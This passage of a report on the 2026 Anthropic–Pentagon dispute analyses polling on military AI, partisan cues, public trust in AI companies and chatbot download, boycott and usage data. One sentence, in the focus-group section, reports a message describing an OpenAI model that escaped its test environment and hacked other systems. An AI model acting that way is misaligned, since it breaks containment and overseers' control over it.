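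Carpenter objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), published on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, and pointed out that even the undecided people in her own survey had leaned towards caution. Horowitz replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that her "path-breaking" survey had been his starting point. Both kinds of question are useful. A bare question captures people's first reaction, while a framed one shows whether they keep that view after hearing an argument, as they would from a government during a war.

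Later polls found similar shifts. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which Americans opposed developing autonomous weapons by 48% to 39%, but supported it by 53% to 32% if other countries developed them first. The Reagan Institute's *US National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025) polled 2,507 adults that autumn. According to Liberty Nation's *Five Take Aways From the Reagan National Defense Survey*, 27% thought putting more AI into military systems was a good idea, and 38% did after hearing that experts saw a strategic advantage in it.

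In both cases the extra information favoured the military. The same is true of YouGov's *Technology and Society* (2026). In this April survey, 60% agreed and 12% disagreed with a statement that somebody will build AI weapons whatever happens and that America's adversaries will not pause to debate them. People can accept that forecast without wanting the weapons. Respondents also heard no opposing statement, and some people tend to agree with any statement a pollster reads out.

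Fear of rivals may increase support for developing AI-controlled weapons more than for using them. In Morning Consult's February survey, 71% agreed that the United States should research and develop these weapons to understand and defend against them, even if it never deployed any. When deployment was an option, 21% chose it and 49% preferred research alone.

### Do general attitudes to AI explain support?

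*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) examines the attitudes behind such answers. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 internet users online for the study, 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Finland. Fieldwork ran from 28 January to 2 March 2026, so its last days overlapped with the public row over Anthropic.

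The study compared three explanations for people's views on military AI. People might treat it like any other AI and accept it if they think AI is good for society. They might think first of killer robots, and object to every military use because they think it is wrong for machines to decide who dies. Or they might see military AI as a tool of force, which hawks would welcome and doves would not.

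Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three were not lethal: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and steering drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and running a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Jungherr and colleagues averaged the six ratings and used a regression to estimate how strongly each attitude was associated with support, holding the others constant.

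General attitudes to AI best predicted how people rated military AI. People who scored one point higher on belief in AI's benefits rated military AI 0.45 points higher on average. The corresponding difference was 0.17 points for hawkishness and practically zero (−0.01) for moral opposition to autonomous killing.

That last result depends on averaging six uses, most of which involve no autonomous killing. When Jungherr and colleagues looked only at the autonomous defence system, moral opposition did predict lower support, though belief in AI's benefits was still about four times as strong a predictor. The system was also the least popular of the six uses in every country. The objection to autonomous killing is therefore real but doesn't extend to uses such as analysing satellite images. This fits the position of Anthropic, which accepted most military work and refused only a small part of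 it.

More surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents may want their own country to have a dangerous technology because its enemies will. Others may think AI is powerful enough to do both good and harm. The result could also reflect how people answer surveys. Agreement raised a person's score on both the risk and the benefit questions, so anyone who habitually picks high numbers would appear worried about AI, hopeful about it and supportive of its military use. That habit could have inflated the main result too.

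A survey taken at one time can't show that liking AI causes people to support its military use. This survey also provides little evidence about everyday experience, because it asked whether AI would bring economic growth or help governments manage crises, not about people's experience with their appliances. Jungherr and colleagues nonetheless suggest that "smart toasters" may matter more than killer robots.

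The American answers also contain a framing effect. On average, Americans gave 6.05 out of 7 to the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, but they gave the autonomous defence system 4.31, a little above the scale's midpoint of 4. (The paper puts the midpoint at 3.5, which is wrong for a scale from 1 to 7.) The system breaks the rule they endorsed, but the description calls it defensive and its targets "enemy units". About a fifth of the Americans didn't rate the system.

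YouGov's March poll suggests that attitudes to AI also affect views on the limits companies set on military use. Americans who expected AI to be bad for society backed the companies over the military by 52% to 18%, while those who expected it to be good split 40% for the companies and 45% for the military. Party made about twice as much difference, with the companies' lead 77 points bigger among Democrats than among Republicans, compared with 39 points bigger among the pessimists than among the optimists.

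### Party cues

Few voters have studied military procurement. On unfamiliar issues, many base their own position on what politicians they already trust or dislike say. Political scientists call these signals party cues. The cues here were unusually clear because a Republican president and his defence secretary publicly attacked the company by name.

The polls are consistent with people following partisan cues. In Morning Consult's survey, taken before Trump's order, Democrats were 15 points more likely than Republicans to take the companies' side. The gap was 40 points in YouGov's poll in early March and 64 in Change Research's, which named Hegseth. In February, Republicans who had heard of the dispute were almost evenly divided on penalising Anthropic, with 44% thinking it necessary for national security and 39% thinking it overreach. Two weeks later, Republicans sided with Hegseth by more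 than four to one.

Cues can also push respondents away from the position of the person named. In the *Economist* poll, YouGov (2026) found that 29% of Americans viewed Hegseth favourably and 43% unfavourably. His name probably helped Anthropic among Democrats and independents and hurt it among Republicans. A poll that names him therefore partly measures what people think of the Trump administration.

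But Republicans also differ from Democrats on military matters for reasons that have nothing to do with Anthropic. Gallup found them more supportive of AI-enabled weapons in 2025, before the dispute. When Quinnipiac asked about AI target selection without naming a company or official, Republicans favoured it by 56% to 27%, while Democrats opposed it by 72% to 20%. In a summer survey by the Reagan Institute (2026), 64% of Republicans preferred decisive action before threats grow, and 66% of Democrats preferred restraint. A voter with the Republican majority's views could side with Hegseth regardless of who he was.

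Both explanations are probably right, but the polls can't show how much each contributes because they differed in their questions as well as their dates. None of these pollsters ran a proper test, which would give randomly chosen voters the same account of the dispute with or without the politicians' names.

### Does "the public" back the limits?

The Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026) argues that the administration's demand for "all lawful uses" runs counter to American public opinion. It cites the 80% of adults who want the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slows. This is weak support for the claim, because a voter can want the government to regulate AI companies and also want the military to be free of conditions set by those companies.

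The polls on the dispute are better evidence, and they partly support the claim. In all three polls that offered the choice, more people sided with the company than with the military, though only Morning Consult found a majority. But Republicans sided with the military in both March polls. In Morning Consult's survey, they also supported using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply, by 54% to 29%, while Democrats opposed it by 57% to 28%.

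Republicans are closer to everyone else on domestic surveillance. In the Demand Progress poll, 52% of them opposed forcing companies to give unrestricted access for analysing citizens' data. Morning Consult found that 71% of Republicans thought warrantless AI monitoring of Americans violates the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. They were more divided on AI-powered mass surveillance in general, with 45% calling it too dangerous and 40% calling it necessary.

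Large majorities in both parties would probably support, at least at first, a law requiring a human decision before any use of lethal force. When a company asks for the same requirement in a contract and a Republican administration objects, most of the company's support comes from Democrats and independents.

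## How far the public trusts AI companies and their leaders

Nearly half of voters sided with Anthropic when Change Research described its dispute with Hegseth to them in March 2026, but far fewer Americans trust the company. In Morning Consult's surveys from March and April, which gave people only the company's name, 17% of adults trusted Anthropic to do the right thing, 9% distrusted it and 73% had no opinion, according to *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026). Most Americans seem to know too little about Anthropic to trust or distrust it, whatever they think of its usage limits.

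### Trust in the industry

About 73% of American adults worry that AI companies have not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll covered in International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). In the same poll, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly than to keep the United States ahead of other countries, while 23% thought keeping the lead was more important. Someone who thinks the companies have done too little to prevent harm does not necessarily think they are dishonest.

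General unease about AI is different from distrust of AI companies. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), which surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, found that 52% felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life and 9% felt more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one. In 2021 the ratio was about two to one, as Roser (2026) notes in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. But Pew's question doesn't mention companies, and somebody could feel more concerned than excited because of what schoolchildren or scammers do with AI.

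Questions about the people in charge come closer to measuring trust. On 6 May 2026 Morning Consult asked 1,048 adults whether they agreed with a series of statements about American AI companies. Only 12% agreed that the companies' leaders "are generally credible and trustworthy", which Laughlin calls a red flag. But only 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, so at least 60% agreed with neither statement. Only 13% agreed that AI companies "are sincerely interested in limiting the potential harms of their products", which is more discouraging for a company that wants to be known for caution.

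Anthropic got a similar result from its survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, in which 15% trusted AI companies to make key decisions, according to Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer*. In October, Johnson (2026) wrote in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most voters don't trust the leaders of AI companies to decide in society's best interests. On 13 November, YouGov asked Americans, "How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?" (YouGov, 2026). Questions like these treat the leaders as one group, so respondents can't rate one chief executive differently from another.

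The public distrusts AI companies less than some other institutions. Morning Consult asked who could be trusted to use AI responsibly, and subtracted the percentage who said "no" from the percentage who said "yes". AI companies scored −14, large technology companies −18, news organisations −22 and the federal government −28. Some of the voters who took Anthropic's side against Hegseth may have distrusted both but distrusted the government more. AI companies scored +11 among people earning at least $100,000 and −22 among people earning under $50,000.

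Most people in Britain have a negative opinion of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*. In *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, Hale (2026) reports on YouGov's polling in early October and puts the share who "aren't fans of AI giants" at three in five. Morning Consult's American rankings show a similar pattern, with AI the tenth most distrusted of 198 kinds of business. On average, 25.5% of the people who know an AI brand distrust it, compared with 32.2% for tobacco brands.

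People outside the United States and Britain are often much more trusting. ChatGPT's net trust (the percentage who trust it minus the percentage who don't) is 72.5 in India and 55.5 in Brazil, but 18.0 in the United States and 11.2 in Britain. It is even lower in Sweden (10.5) and the Netherlands (10.0), so Laughlin goes too far in concluding that distrust is "almost entirely concentrated" in rich English-speaking countries. The spread shows that people don't automatically distrust the technology.

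### Company by company

Morning Consult also asks about each AI brand. In the table, "trust" combines the answers "a lot" and "some", and "distrust" combines "not much" and "not at all". The last column leaves out everyone without an opinion. All figures are percentages of American adults in March and April 2026.

| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Trust among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
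| Gemini | 38 | 15 | 47 | 72 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37 | 16 | 47 | 70 |
| Anthropic | 17 | 9 | 73 | 65 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 23 | 44 | 58 |
| Meta AI | 38 | 30 | 32 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 16 | 16 | 68 | 50 |

Anthropic's net trust of +8 is about the same as OpenAI's +9 and Meta AI's +8. Among people with an opinion, Anthropic is trusted somewhat more than either, but less than Gemini or Copilot. Its caution may have given it a modest advantage over OpenAI among people who know both companies. Google and Microsoft are trusted more, though neither is famous for a stance like Anthropic's.

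Part of their lead may come from the list's mix of products (Gemini and Copilot) and companies (Anthropic and OpenAI). Americans give ChatGPT a net trust of +18, twice what they give its maker, OpenAI. Perhaps people judge products by how useful they have found them, and companies by their motives. Some people who like Claude may not know that Anthropic makes it.

Anthropic looks much stronger in the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of the reputations of America's most visible companies. Axios (2026) reported that Anthropic ranked 15th in 2026 and OpenAI 68th. OpenAI's score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, while Anthropic's differed by one point between the parties. Anthropic's small gap is surprising, given how heavily Republicans sided with Hegseth in the Change Research poll.

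The way the pollster chose its raters explains some of this. The Harris Poll (2026) let people rate only companies they said they were very or somewhat familiar with, and about 325 people rated each one. Republicans who felt they knew Anthropic were probably not typical Republicans. Most of the interview period, 13 February to 3 March, also came before Trump attacked the company on 27 February. Axios (2026) lists business trajectory and relevance as parts of reputation, alongside trust and character, which helps a company that is growing fast. The ranking suggests that people who knew Anthropic early in 2026 thought well of it, but it can't show how the wider public would have judged it.

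### Before and after the dispute

If refusing the Pentagon made people trust Anthropic more, its net trust should have risen after February 2026. In Morning Consult's surveys, Anthropic's net trust rose 1.4 points between April 2025 and April 2026, while OpenAI's fell 2.2 points.

Neither change is large enough to mean much. The survey rules out a huge jump in trust but could miss a small one, because Morning Consult interviews between 700 and 5,000 people a month about each brand. Even with 5,000 in both months, chance could move Anthropic's net score by about 2 points in either direction and OpenAI's by about 3. With 700, the margin for Anthropic would be more than 5 points.

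A comparison a year apart also can't separate the effect of the dispute from everything else that happened. Average net trust across ten leading AI brands rose to about 12 in October 2025, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Laughlin links the fall to news of layoffs, deepfakes and harm to chatbot users' mental health. Anthropic could have lost trust in the autumn along with the other brands and regained it in March, and the April figures would look the same. Seven of the ten brands lost net trust over the year, so Anthropic did better than most by holding steady.

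Gemini gained the most, at six points. Two months before the period began, Google had dropped its promise not to design AI for weapons. There is no sign that the reversal reduced public trust in Google, though few people may have noticed it. Google also has an older reputation to rely on, whereas most people have no past experience with Anthropic.

The Harris ranking offers little evidence of how the companies' standing has changed. Anthropic has no earlier score because it first appeared in the ranking in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). OpenAI ranked 68th in 2026, the same as in 2024 (Axios, *X vs. Nvidia*, 2024), but the 2026 interviews ended only four days after it announced its Pentagon deal.

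Online discussion did shift quickly. The analytics firm Pulsar scored how positive the discussion of each company was from 20 February to 4 March. Anthropic scored 61.2 out of 100 and OpenAI 55.5 before the deal, and Anthropic gained further ground afterwards, according to Digiday. But people who post about AI contracts already have opinions about AI companies, unlike the 73% who had no opinion of Anthropic.

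### The poll of young adults

In August 2026 the news channel CNBC and Generation Lab, a research firm that studies young Americans, published a poll of people aged 18 to 34. It listed nine technology leaders and asked, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" Dario Amodei of Anthropic got 24%, ahead of only Peter Thiel and Alex Karp, both of Palantir. Satya Nadella of Microsoft came first with 35%, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI with 31%, Elon Musk with 30% and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta with 29%, according to TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least*.

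The gap between Amodei and Altman is larger than sampling error, the variation that comes from interviewing some people rather than everyone. The poll had 1,088 respondents, according to Enterprise DNA's *Young Workers Distrust AI Leaders*. Since the same people rated both men, the margin depends on how many trusted one but not the other. It is widest if nobody trusted both, which would mean that 31% trusted only Altman and 24% trusted only Amodei:

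1.96 × √[(0.31 + 0.24 − 0.07²) / 1,088] = 0.044

The margin of error is therefore at most 4.4 percentage points for a simple random sample, which is smaller than the 7-point gap. Zuckerberg's 5-point lead only just exceeds his margin of 4.3, and pollsters' weighting to make the sample representative could widen that margin to 5 points or more. The two-point difference between Amodei and Google's Sundar Pichai, who got 26%, could easily be due to chance.

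The formula does not cover bias in how a pollster finds respondents. This bias can be severe in opt-in polls of young people. Roser cites one such poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to people it had recruited at random, 3% agreed.

A bigger problem is that people who didn't recognise a name, such as Amodei's, may well have chosen "don't trust". *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 69% answered "don't trust" for Altman, 70% for Musk and 71% for Zuckerberg. For each man, this percentage and the percentage who trusted him add up to exactly 100, so the published results have no category for "don't know".

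A difference in name recognition alone could produce the gap between Altman and Amodei. Suppose that 40% of the people who know of an executive trust him, and that everyone else answers "don't trust". An executive known to 77.5% of respondents would be trusted by 31%, like Altman, and one known to 60% would be trusted by 24%, like Amodei. The people who had heard of each executive would trust them equally.

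A poll for the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, shows how much a "don't know" option can affect a comparison between leaders. In January, 26% of about 1,800 respondents had a favourable opinion of Altman and 33% of Zuckerberg. But 44% had no opinion of Altman, compared with 18% for Zuckerberg. Among those with an opinion, Altman was ahead, 47% to 40%.

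Recognition can't explain the whole CNBC ranking. Nadella came first, though he is surely less famous than Musk or Zuckerberg. Perhaps his low profile helped him, or people were thinking of Microsoft. Musk also ranked above Amodei, even though Musk's company xAI is the fifth most distrusted of the 3,198 brands Morning Consult tracks, among people who know each brand. If the poll mainly measured which companies people think are careful, Musk should have ranked lower.

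Someone who has never heard of Amodei can still reasonably answer "don't trust", because they have no grounds for relying on him. The poll is decent evidence that few young Americans trust him, but weak evidence that three-quarters of them have judged him irresponsible, as the headlines implied. 18- to 34-year-olds also don't represent the whole country. In Morning Consult's surveys, Generation Z gives AI brands an average net trust of 4.1, compared with 17.7 among millennials.

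### Why caution earns so little trust

The simplest explanation is that many people don't know who Anthropic is. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports a survey of 2,187 registered voters, conducted from 13 to 20 March 2026, that asked which companies they had heard of. In it, 47% had heard of Anthropic, compared with 74% for OpenAI and 96% for Google. Only 1.8% claimed to know Moros, a company the researchers had invented, so few people were bluffing. The survey took place within weeks of the ban and the designation, when Anthropic was in the news more than usual.

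The last column of the table tests this explanation by leaving out people without an opinion, and there Anthropic moves ahead of OpenAI. If the people left out came to hold the same views as those with an opinion, Anthropic's net trust would rise from +8 to about +31, but there's no good reason to expect that. Alvarez and colleagues found that recognition of Anthropic was 20 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, and 26 points higher among people with a postgraduate degree than among people with no education beyond high school. College graduates trust AI brands more than other people do, and Democrats trust them less than Republicans do, so it isn't clear whether Anthropic's present audience skews its figures up or down.

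Being well known can also bring distrust. Most Americans have an opinion of Meta AI, and 30% distrust it, more than three times the share who distrust Anthropic.

Amodei instead called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" rooted in decades of scepticism about big institutions, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). Americans, he said, "always suspect that we are cooking up some new way to screw them over" (quoted by Common Dreams (2026)). This view is convenient for the head of an AI company because it spreads the blame widely, but polling partly supports it. Gallup (2026) found that most Americans have little or no trust in how businesses in general use AI, and 76% told Quinnipiac (2026) in March that businesses are not transparent enough about it. When YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask Americans about the technology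 in their own words, nearly a third brought up corporate responsibility, often to complain about profit motives or secrecy.

AI companies' scores differ too much for suspicion of the industry to explain them fully. Gemini's net trust is 15 points higher than Anthropic's, and Harris ranked Anthropic 53 places above OpenAI. Probably, distrust of the industry lowers every company's score, but people still distinguish between the companies they know.

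The third possibility is that warnings backfire. Anthropic tells the public that AI could do enormous damage, and it builds AI. A listener might conclude that the company is honest, since the warning could put customers off, or that it is reckless, since it builds AI anyway. The same warning could therefore raise the company's perceived integrity and lower its perceived benevolence, two of the grounds for trust discussed earlier. Warnings about jobs may be the riskiest, because listeners can easily imagine losing their own. Axios says that AI executives' predictions of job losses are "fueling Americans' apprehension". But people can be apprehensive about AI without distrusting the executives who predict job losses, and the poll results that Axios gives don't test whether the predictions cause either reaction.

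Warnings may do less harm than this suggests. In Morning Consult's May survey, 33% agreed that AI companies "dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI risks", so a good many people think the companies warn too little. Only 20% agreed that there was a real risk of AI products ending human civilisation. But that figure depends heavily on the question. Roser reports that in September, 73% told Quinnipiac they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". If most people are already worried, another warning from Amodei may not frighten them much more.

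Focus groups also respond well to warnings. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious had conservative and liberal men and women use handheld dials to record their reactions to messages about AI risk. All four groups responded well to one account, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). The account began with present problems such as job losses and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophes. But it was an argument for safety rules. People can agree that AI needs rules and still have less trust in the company that warned them, especially if the company's own model is the example.

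The surveys and focus groups described here cannot show whether Anthropic's warnings have reduced trust in the company, because they did not vary who gave the warning. A pollster could test this by showing some people a warning from Amodei, others the same warning from an independent scientist, and others no warning, then asking everyone how much they trust Anthropic.

In August, about half of Americans told Just Capital (2026), a nonprofit that studies what the public wants from companies, that a pause in AI development would increase their trust in AI companies. The pause was hypothetical at the time. Pollsters could now ask about a real but much smaller case, Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model, though they would first need to check how many people have heard of it.

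## What consumers did after the dispute

Most Americans had no opinion of Anthropic in the spring of 2026, but in the days after the Pentagon ban, enough people downloaded Claude to move it past ChatGPT to the top of Apple's US app chart. A download, deletion or payment shows what somebody chose but not why. Most of the published figures are estimates by analytics firms, because Apple, Google and the AI companies release few of their own.

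### The first weekend

Lee (2026) gives daily US estimates from Sensor Tower, one of these firms, in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. On Friday 27 February, the day of the ban, downloads of Claude rose 37% from the day before. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement that night. On Saturday Claude's downloads rose another 51%, and Claude took first place among free iPhone apps. The same day, uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295%, its downloads fell 13%, and its one-star reviews rose 775%. ChatGPT's downloads fell a further 5% on Sunday. On Monday Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

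The uninstall figure sounds like an exodus, but it compares one day with the day before, and Sensor Tower did not publish the number it started from. Suppose that 0.2% of users delete ChatGPT on a normal day. After a 295% rise, the share is:

0.2% × (1 + 2.95) = 0.79%

Out of 1,000 users, about eight delete the app instead of two, and the other 992 keep it.

Small daily losses can add up, though. Uninstalls stayed high for at least two weeks, and *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) puts the peak at roughly 200% above average in the week of 9 to 15 March. If uninstalls ran at three times an assumed normal rate of 0.2% a day for all 16 days from 28 February to 15 March, ChatGPT would have lost about 6.4% of its app users on top of its usual losses. That would matter to any company, but the estimate depends entirely on the 0.2%, which is invented. Deleting the app also doesn't close an account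 or cancel a subscription, and people can still use ChatGPT in a browser.

(Lee also writes that ChatGPT had averaged "a 9% DoD uninstall rate" over the previous month, meaning day over day. This does not mean that 9% of users left each day. It is the average daily change in the number of uninstalls, and such averages run high: a 50% rise followed by a one-third fall ends where it began, but averages out at +8%.)

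ChatGPT's downloads rose 14% on Friday and then fell for two days, ending only about 6% below Thursday's level. Its daily users fell 13% on Saturday, but by Sunday they were only 2% below the previous week's level, so most of Saturday's drop was probably the usual weekend lull.

One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose 775% on Saturday, 100% on Sunday and 480% on Monday, when they reached just over 5,000. ChatGPT must therefore have received about 50 on Friday and 430 on Saturday, so the 775% rise amounted to about 380 more reviews.

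Apple's chart reflects recent downloads, not how many people use an app, and Apple does not publish the formula. ChatGPT was at a disadvantage because most people who wanted it already had it. Lee estimates that its mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's. The chart also covers only iPhones. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* that Claude was fifth on Google's store for Android phones on the Monday.

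### Who QuitGPT counted

A boycott campaign called QuitGPT was already under way. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, activists started it in early 2026, after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Trump. At that point the organisers said more than 17,000 people had pledged on the campaign's website to cancel their subscriptions.

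By 2 March the campaign was claiming that more than 1.5 million people had "taken action". According to *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026), that could mean cancelling a subscription, signing up on the campaign's website or sharing a boycott message on social media. News reports nevertheless often called these people quitters, and Tom's Guide's *Claude hits No. 1 on the App Store as users flee ChatGPT* described them as users who had "already committed to switching". TechRounder found that when the total reached 2.5 million later in March, the organisers explained on their site that they had estimated it from sign-ups there, shares of posts, and app data they considered credible.

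This method could count one person three times, or count somebody who had never used ChatGPT but reposted a message about it. The signatures were probably a small part of the total. When the site's claimed total was 700,000, the organisers spoke of only "tens of thousands" who had signed up to quit, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*. The count later reached four million. It is decent evidence that the campaign spread widely, but it doesn't reliably show how many people quit ChatGPT.

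Even if all 1.5 million had been users who left for good, they would have made up 0.17% of the 900 million people then using ChatGPT each week. If they had all been paying customers, they would have made up 3% of its 50 million subscribers, a loss OpenAI would have noticed.

Leaving ChatGPT did not necessarily mean endorsing Anthropic's limits. QuitGPT recommended Claude, but also Google's Gemini and several small privacy-focused services. Some people who announced that they were leaving gave Brockman's donation as a reason, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*.

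### Claude was already rising

Reports disagree about how far Claude climbed to reach first place, mostly because they start from different days. Sensor Tower ranked it 131st on 30 January, according to PhoneArena's *The top free U.S. App Store app gets to number one*. It was 41st or 42nd just before Anthropic ran its first Super Bowl advertisements on 8 February, and seventh soon afterwards, according to ContentGrip's *Claude’s no-ads message goes viral after Super Bowl jab at ChatGPT*. Lee's figures show that it had fallen out of the top 20 on 22 February. It was sixth by Wednesday 25 February, the day after Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, and fourth on Thursday, according to Geo News' *Amid Anthropic Pentagon dispute, Claude becomes top-rated app on US App Store*. The only real conflict is over Quiroz-Gutierrez's claim that Claude had stayed in the top 10 ever since the advertisements,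 which Sensor Tower's figures contradict.

The Super Bowl advertisements are the most obvious confounder. They mocked chatbots that slip advertising into their answers, just as OpenAI was introducing advertising to ChatGPT. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that Claude had about 63,000 downloads a day in mid-January, 170,000 on the day of the game and 225,000 on 17 February (Ariel, 2026, *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off*). In the week of the game, Claude's downloads were 211% above their mid-January level, while ChatGPT's were down 2% and Gemini's were down 12%.

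The advertisements don't explain the whole rise in downloads, though Ariel credits them with all of it. Downloads peaked nine days after the Super Bowl, in a month when Anthropic also launched products and argued publicly with the Pentagon. Data from the bank BNP Paribas suggest a smaller immediate effect on use. Claude's daily users rose 11% after the game and ChatGPT's rose 2.7%, according to EMARKETER's *Super Bowl ad boosts Anthropic’s Claude 11%*.

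Consumers had other reasons to try Claude or leave ChatGPT. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had made the name familiar to software developers. On the Friday of the ban, Anthropic released a feature that made it easier to import a history from another chatbot, and on the Monday it gave free users memory across conversations, according to Gold in *Anthropic’s Claude is suddenly the most popular iPhone app following Pentagon feud*. Sensor Tower estimates that Anthropic spent almost 13 times as much on American advertising in the first quarter as it had a year earlier. ChatGPT also showed more than seven times as many advertisements in May as in March, which gave users who dislike them more reason to leave.

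Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a brief from another analytics firm, concluded that Claude's success was "largely a case of product advancement and app install campaigns", rather than support for a company under pressure from the government. That is a fair account of February as a whole, but it doesn't explain the last weekend well. Claude's US downloads doubled between Thursday and Saturday, while Gemini's rose only 9%. ChatGPT uninstalls nearly quadrupled the day after OpenAI announced its deal. A three-week-old advertisement can't explain either jump, though the new import feature might explain a little of the rise in Claude's downloads.

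The dispute could have helped Claude even if nobody approved of Anthropic's stance. Gold reported that Google searches for "Anthropic" reached their highest level since the company's founding. Some people must have installed Claude out of curiosity about why the president was angry. Curiosity is a weaker explanation for deleting ChatGPT, so the uninstalls are better evidence that some consumers acted on principle, though the principle may have been opposition to OpenAI or to Trump.

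### How much of it lasted

ChatGPT was back at the top of the iPhone chart around 9 March, after Claude had led for about nine days. According to Huang, Claude led in daily downloads only from 1 to 5 March, and ChatGPT led on every later day up to June. Weekly uninstalls peaked in the same week that 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store* called the backlash "short-lived", so that description was premature.

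Active use is a better measure than downloads of whether people stayed. Apptopia's monthly briefs estimate each app's share of daily users among the seven leading US chatbot apps. The figures are percentages for 2026.

| Month | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1.5 | 45.3 | 25 |
| February | 4 | 42 | 25 |
| March | 10 | 38.7 | 25 |
| April | 13.1 | 38.1 | 25 |

The new users did not leave when coverage of the dispute faded. Claude gained six points in March, compared with two and a half in February and three in April. If March's growth would otherwise have been similar to February's and April's, the dispute added roughly three points. This estimate is crude because some of April's growth may also have come from the dispute, and some of March's from new features and advertising.

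The boycott's effect is much harder to see in ChatGPT's figures. ChatGPT's share fell 3.3 points in March, the same as in February, and it had been losing an average of two and a half points a month since August 2025. Before the dispute, Gemini gained most of the share ChatGPT lost. ChatGPT's daily users fell by only about 3% in March because the whole market grew 5%.

Huang writes that many people who deleted ChatGPT "appeared to switch to Claude", but Apptopia wrote in its June brief that Claude was "not stealing consumers on mobile from ChatGPT". In January, 58.3% of Claude's users also used ChatGPT, and that share had since risen. Both firms could be partly right if a minority switched in anger while a larger number added Claude and kept ChatGPT. People who kept both apps still made a choice in Claude's favour, but they weren't boycotting ChatGPT.

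Paying for a chatbot shows more commitment than downloading it. The research firm Indagari tracks card payments by about 28 million American consumers. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* reports that the steepest rise in new Claude subscribers ran from late January through February, so the rise began well before the ban. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports that sign-ups spiked in March and that the number of paying consumers kept growing, reaching about 75% above January's level by mid-May. Indagari's earlier figures showed subscriptions more than doubling in early 2026. Either the two comparisons start from different dates, or some early subscribers soon cancelled.

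Claude was also getting better at keeping users before the Pentagon dispute became news. Apptopia estimates that Claude's churn, the share of users who stop using the app, fell from 55% in August 2025 to 36% in February 2026, compared with 25% for ChatGPT. In June, ChatGPT still kept a larger share of new sign-ups than Claude, though the gap was narrowing.

By late 2026 both ChatGPT and Claude were much bigger. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in late February, passed a billion in August and had about 1.2 billion by the autumn. Claude's mobile app grew from 9 million monthly users in August 2025 to 157 million a year later, according to estimates in The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) reports that Claude drew 11.7% of the world's visits to chatbot websites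 in October, up from under 2% a year before.

The size of ChatGPT's lead over Claude depends on the measure. Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's share of AI assistant users at 46.4% in May and Claude's at 10.3%. The research firm Graphite, which counted every visit to a website or app, estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81% of activity across six chatbots in September and that no rival reached 10%, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Claude once a week counts as one user of each, but adds far more to ChatGPT's visits. Graphite also found that ChatGPT's activity was flat from July 2025 to June 2026 and then grew again. The stall began seven months before the Pentagon deal, so the boycott did not cause it.

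Claude's users seem unusually willing to pay. In a November ranking in Sina's *全球AI App收入榜单来了，Claude用8%的用户收到21%的钱* (2026), Claude's app had 8% as many users as ChatGPT's but 21.8% as much revenue, or about 2.7 times as much per user. That could reflect loyalty to the company, but people who use a chatbot for work also have more reason to subscribe.

### What other boycotts achieved

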